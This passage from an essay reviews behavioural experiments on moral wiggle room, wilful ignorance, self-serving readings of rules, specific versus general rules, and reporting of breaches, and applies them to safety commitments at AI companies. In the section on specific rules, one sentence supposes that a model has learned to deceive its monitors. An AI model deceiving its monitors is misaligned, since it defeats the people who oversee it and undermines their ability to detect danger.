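People can also avoid learning the facts they would need to apply a rule. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a game in which one player chose between option A, which paid her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When she could see all the payments, she usually chose option B.

In another version, the stranger's payments had a 50% chance of being swapped, in which case option A was better for both of them. The player could find out for free by clicking a button. Many players did not click, and most of them took the $6.

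Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, wondered whether people had just avoided an extra click. They repeated the experiment with 54 students and got similar results. They used paper folders that made finding out and not finding out equally easy, and arranged the payments so that even the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what.

| Result | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
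|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair option when they could see all the payments | 74% | 78% |
| Chose not to find out | 44% | 53% |
| Chose the fair option when payments were hidden and interests in fact conflicted | 37% | 22% |
| Chose the fair option after looking and finding a conflict | 75% | 40% |

Only half of Larson and Capra's students made these choices, so their percentages come from very few people. The overall pattern has much better support. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they were given it.

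The size of the effect varies a lot. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. Some experiments, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Grossman and Hua also point out that some people stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention, not because they want an excuse.

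These games contain no written rule, but they are relevant because an engineer often needs to know a fact before she can apply a rule. In the invented drone-video case, the engineer had to know what the analyst would do with the clips. She could have asked, and Anthropic now has a pathway for informal questions about its scaling policy. The experiments suggest that some staff won't use such a pathway, even if asking takes no effort and carries no risk, because the answer might oblige them to do something they don't want to do.

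A company may be able to reduce this kind of ignorance by changing what happens when staff do nothing. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of players stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed. The share fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of a model's test results, so those who do nothing don't get one. If the company sent the summary to everyone working on the model, with the same limits on sensitive information, many more of them would probably know what the tests had found.

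### How a convenient reading becomes a sincere one

Suppose a framework requires new tests after any "material" change to a model, and an engineer has to decide whether her fine-tuned model needs them. The tests would delay the launch by two weeks. "Material" could mean any measurable gain in a dangerous skill, or only a gain big enough to change the model's risk rating. The second meaning would let her launch on time, so she looks for reasons to prefer it. She finds some, because the word does allow that meaning, and then stops looking. Her colleagues, who also want to launch, agree with her, and by now she honestly believes she has followed the rule.

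Experiments support several of these steps. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) reports four experiments on how people report uncertain information that only they have. People with a reason to distort the information did so, but they didn't just report whatever suited them best. They distorted it more when it was vaguer, even when they had the same amount to gain or lose by misreporting. For example, a hypothetical tester who thinks a model's danger score is between 40 and 60 might report 42, but if she knew it was between 49 and 51, she would probably not report a score below 49.

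It is harder to show that people believe their own convenient readings. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes an attempt to do so by the economist Konow. Pairs of participants each filled ten envelopes, but one person in each pair earned more per envelope for arbitrary reasons. The better-paid person then divided the pair's total earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterwards, Konow unexpectedly asked the same people to divide the earnings of two strangers who had been paid at the same unequal rates.

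They had nothing to gain from this second division, but on average they gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who had never divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally. After leaving out participants whose choices didn't fit the theory, Konow found the bias in 39% of the rest. The biased participants seem to have persuaded themselves that someone with a higher pay rate deserved a larger share. Spiekermann says they may instead have identified with the stranger who was in their own position.

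People also overestimate how many others accept the reading that favours them. Spiekermann recounts an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to split $10 with another. The proposer could choose an equal split, take $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Among the proposers, 81% considered the coin toss fair, and they guessed that 76% of the receivers would agree, but only 51% did. Executives who benefit from a loose reading of a safety commitment could make the same mistake about their staff, and be sincerely surprised when staff object at an all-hands meeting.

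Self-interest can also lead people to read a rule too strictly. An engineer who dislikes military work has a reason to interpret "weapons" broadly, and may be just as sincere as a colleague who interprets it narrowly. The incentives in these experiments were mainly financial, so the results show little about how strongly moral convictions affect the way people read a rule.

### Specific rules and general ones

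Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, found across five studies that specific rules led to more ethical decisions than general ones because people made fewer excuses to themselves. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that people feared getting caught and that they couldn't see how the general rule applied.

But the specific rules had no effect on unethical behaviour that they didn't explicitly mention. General rules had some effect, and it varied less with the type of behaviour. Giving people both kinds of rule worked no better than a specific rule alone, perhaps because the specific rule affected how they interpreted the general one. OpenAI's January 2024 usage policy combined the two. It had a general rule against harming others and gave weapons as an example. On this evidence, some readers may have taken the rule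 to be mostly about weapons.

This is a serious limitation for AI companies because their models keep acquiring abilities that no rule covers. Suppose a policy requires testers to stop work if a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. That rule would not guide a tester who notices that the model has learned to deceive its monitors, and adding a sentence about avoiding serious harm might not help much.

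*Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees* (Hassan, Pandey and Pandey, 2020) found that general ethical guidelines from a manager reduced unethical behaviour more than specific ones did. It reports two experiments in which participants responded to short written cases. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased the finding. Participants with specific guidelines used the details to explain ethical concerns away, while those with general guidelines recognised the concerns and were less likely to play them down.

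The two findings may be compatible. People have little to argue about when a case clearly falls under a specific rule, but when it almost does, they can use each detail of the rule to argue that it doesn't apply. For example, a ban on "releasing a model to the public before biological testing" would settle most ordinary launches, but an engineer who wanted to give an untested model to 50 business customers could argue that they weren't the public. This explanation is a guess, and neither study is known to have tested it.

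A rule can also discourage people from looking into matters they would otherwise consider important. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024) ran an online money-sharing game in which participants could look up some of the payments before choosing. Participants treated this information as important when there was no rule, but followed a rule from an authority without looking. Following a rule without looking is useful when the rule is good, since a company doesn't want every engineer to reconsider whether a required test is worthwhile, but it is harmful when the required tests miss the danger.

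Wording may also matter less than what other people do. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared precise legal rules with open standards, such as a duty to act reasonably. Rules and standards differed in their effects on compliance only when participants had information about social norms. This seems to conflict with the traffic-light game, in which the yellow light reduced compliance even when players saw nobody else. But an open standard still applies in every case, whereas players may have taken the yellow light to mean that the rule no longer did.

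Most of these studies compared specific rules with general ones, which is not quite the same as comparing clear rules with unclear ones. None appears to have tested a clear rule that leaves the decision to a particular official, such as the earlier rule about asking the general counsel. So they can't show whether such a rule avoids both the excuses that vague wording allows and the gaps that specific wording leaves.

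### From disapproval to reporting

An employee is unlikely to report conduct that she considers acceptable. Molleman and colleagues also asked 1,606 other people to rate how socially appropriate it was to leave the traffic light early, on a scale from 1 to 4. Leaving at nine seconds scored 1.81 on average when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow. Raters earned a bonus if their answer matched another rater's, so the scores reflect what they thought other people would say. An engineer who expects her colleagues to consider a breach acceptable has less reason to risk reporting it, but the study did not test this, since the raters had nobody to report to.

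Grossman and Hua mention an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which people could partly escape blame by staying ignorant of the harm they might do. If colleagues assign blame the same way, they may hesitate to report a manager who never asked what a customer wanted the model for, even if they would report one who knew.

*The Effect of Specific Rules on Leaders' Disciplining Behavior Towards Ethical Transgressions*, a master's thesis by van Hoesel (2017), offers weak evidence that specific rules prompt leaders to discipline employees who behave unethically. But a leader who disciplines a subordinate risks much less than an engineer who reports an executive, so the result may not apply to whistleblowing.

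None of this evidence measures how often staff recognise a breach. As a rough illustration, suppose unclear wording cut recognition by a third, about as much as the yellow light cut compliance. If each of ten independent witnesses had a 0.6 chance of recognising a breach under a clear rule, each would have a 0.4 chance under an unclear one. With the earlier invented figures for knowing a reporting channel (0.6) and being willing to use it (0.5), the chance of at least one report would fall from 86% to 72%.

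### Would engineers at an AI company behave the same way?

Most of these experiments involved trivial sums of money, and breaking the traffic-light rule hurt nobody. An engineer at an AI company might have valuable shares that depend on a launch, and a mistake could kill people. According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information less when acting fairly costs them less, which suggests that they avoid it more when acting fairly is expensive, as it could be for that engineer. But people are more willing to stay ignorant when their selfish choice is unlikely to harm anyone, so a grave danger should make engineers more careful. Time pressure increases wilful ignorance, which is a reason to settle doubtful cases well before launch week.

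Spiekermann describes an experiment with larger sums and members of the public, in which Ockenfels and Werner had 701 people play a sharing game through a German newspaper's website. Each player had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share, and one randomly chosen pair received real money. A player with €3,000 could give €500 and let the receiver assume that this was half of €1,000. Among players with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the receiver would not learn the true amount, compared with 2.6% when the receiver would. This suggests that people outside student laboratories also exploit uncertainty, though few did in this experiment.

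Engineers understand the models far better than online volunteers do, so they may notice sooner that a convenient reading of a rule makes no technical sense. But they can also come up with better arguments for that reading. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Companies make most important decisions in groups. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the Dana game in which two people choose. A third person lost out only if both chose selfishly, and each was much more likely to do so than someone deciding alone. A model release may involve testers, an advisory group and the chief executive, each of whom can assume that somebody else would have objected to a real problem. Spiekermann adds that people find it easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

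But players in the traffic-light game were anonymous, and Molleman and colleagues suggest that people might exploit ambiguity less if others were watching. A group probably does better than an individual if at least one member has a reason to defend the strict reading and feels safe doing so, but it may do worse if everyone wants to launch.

A rule's effect also depends on who introduces it. In *When Rules Really Make a Difference*, Mulder and Nelissen ran three studies in which a leader introduced rules requiring people to cooperate. The rules made people feel morally obliged to cooperate if the leader was self-sacrificing, but not if self-interested. Only self-sacrificing leaders could increase cooperation through rules without near-perfect monitoring. At an AI company, staff who have seen their leaders give up revenue for safety may take a safety commitment more seriously than staff who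 regard it as public relations, even if the wording is identical.

A company could test how wording affects its own staff by extending the scenario test described earlier. It could randomly give half of its engineers the current version of a clause and the other half a clearer version, then ask both groups whether each case is a breach and whether they would report it. With 100 engineers in each group, and results close to the 58% and 39% in the traffic-light game, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. The company would probably detect a difference of 19 points, as in the game, but could easily miss one half that size. It would need to treat the answers about reporting more cautiously than those about recognising a breach, because saying that one would report an executive is much easier than doing it.
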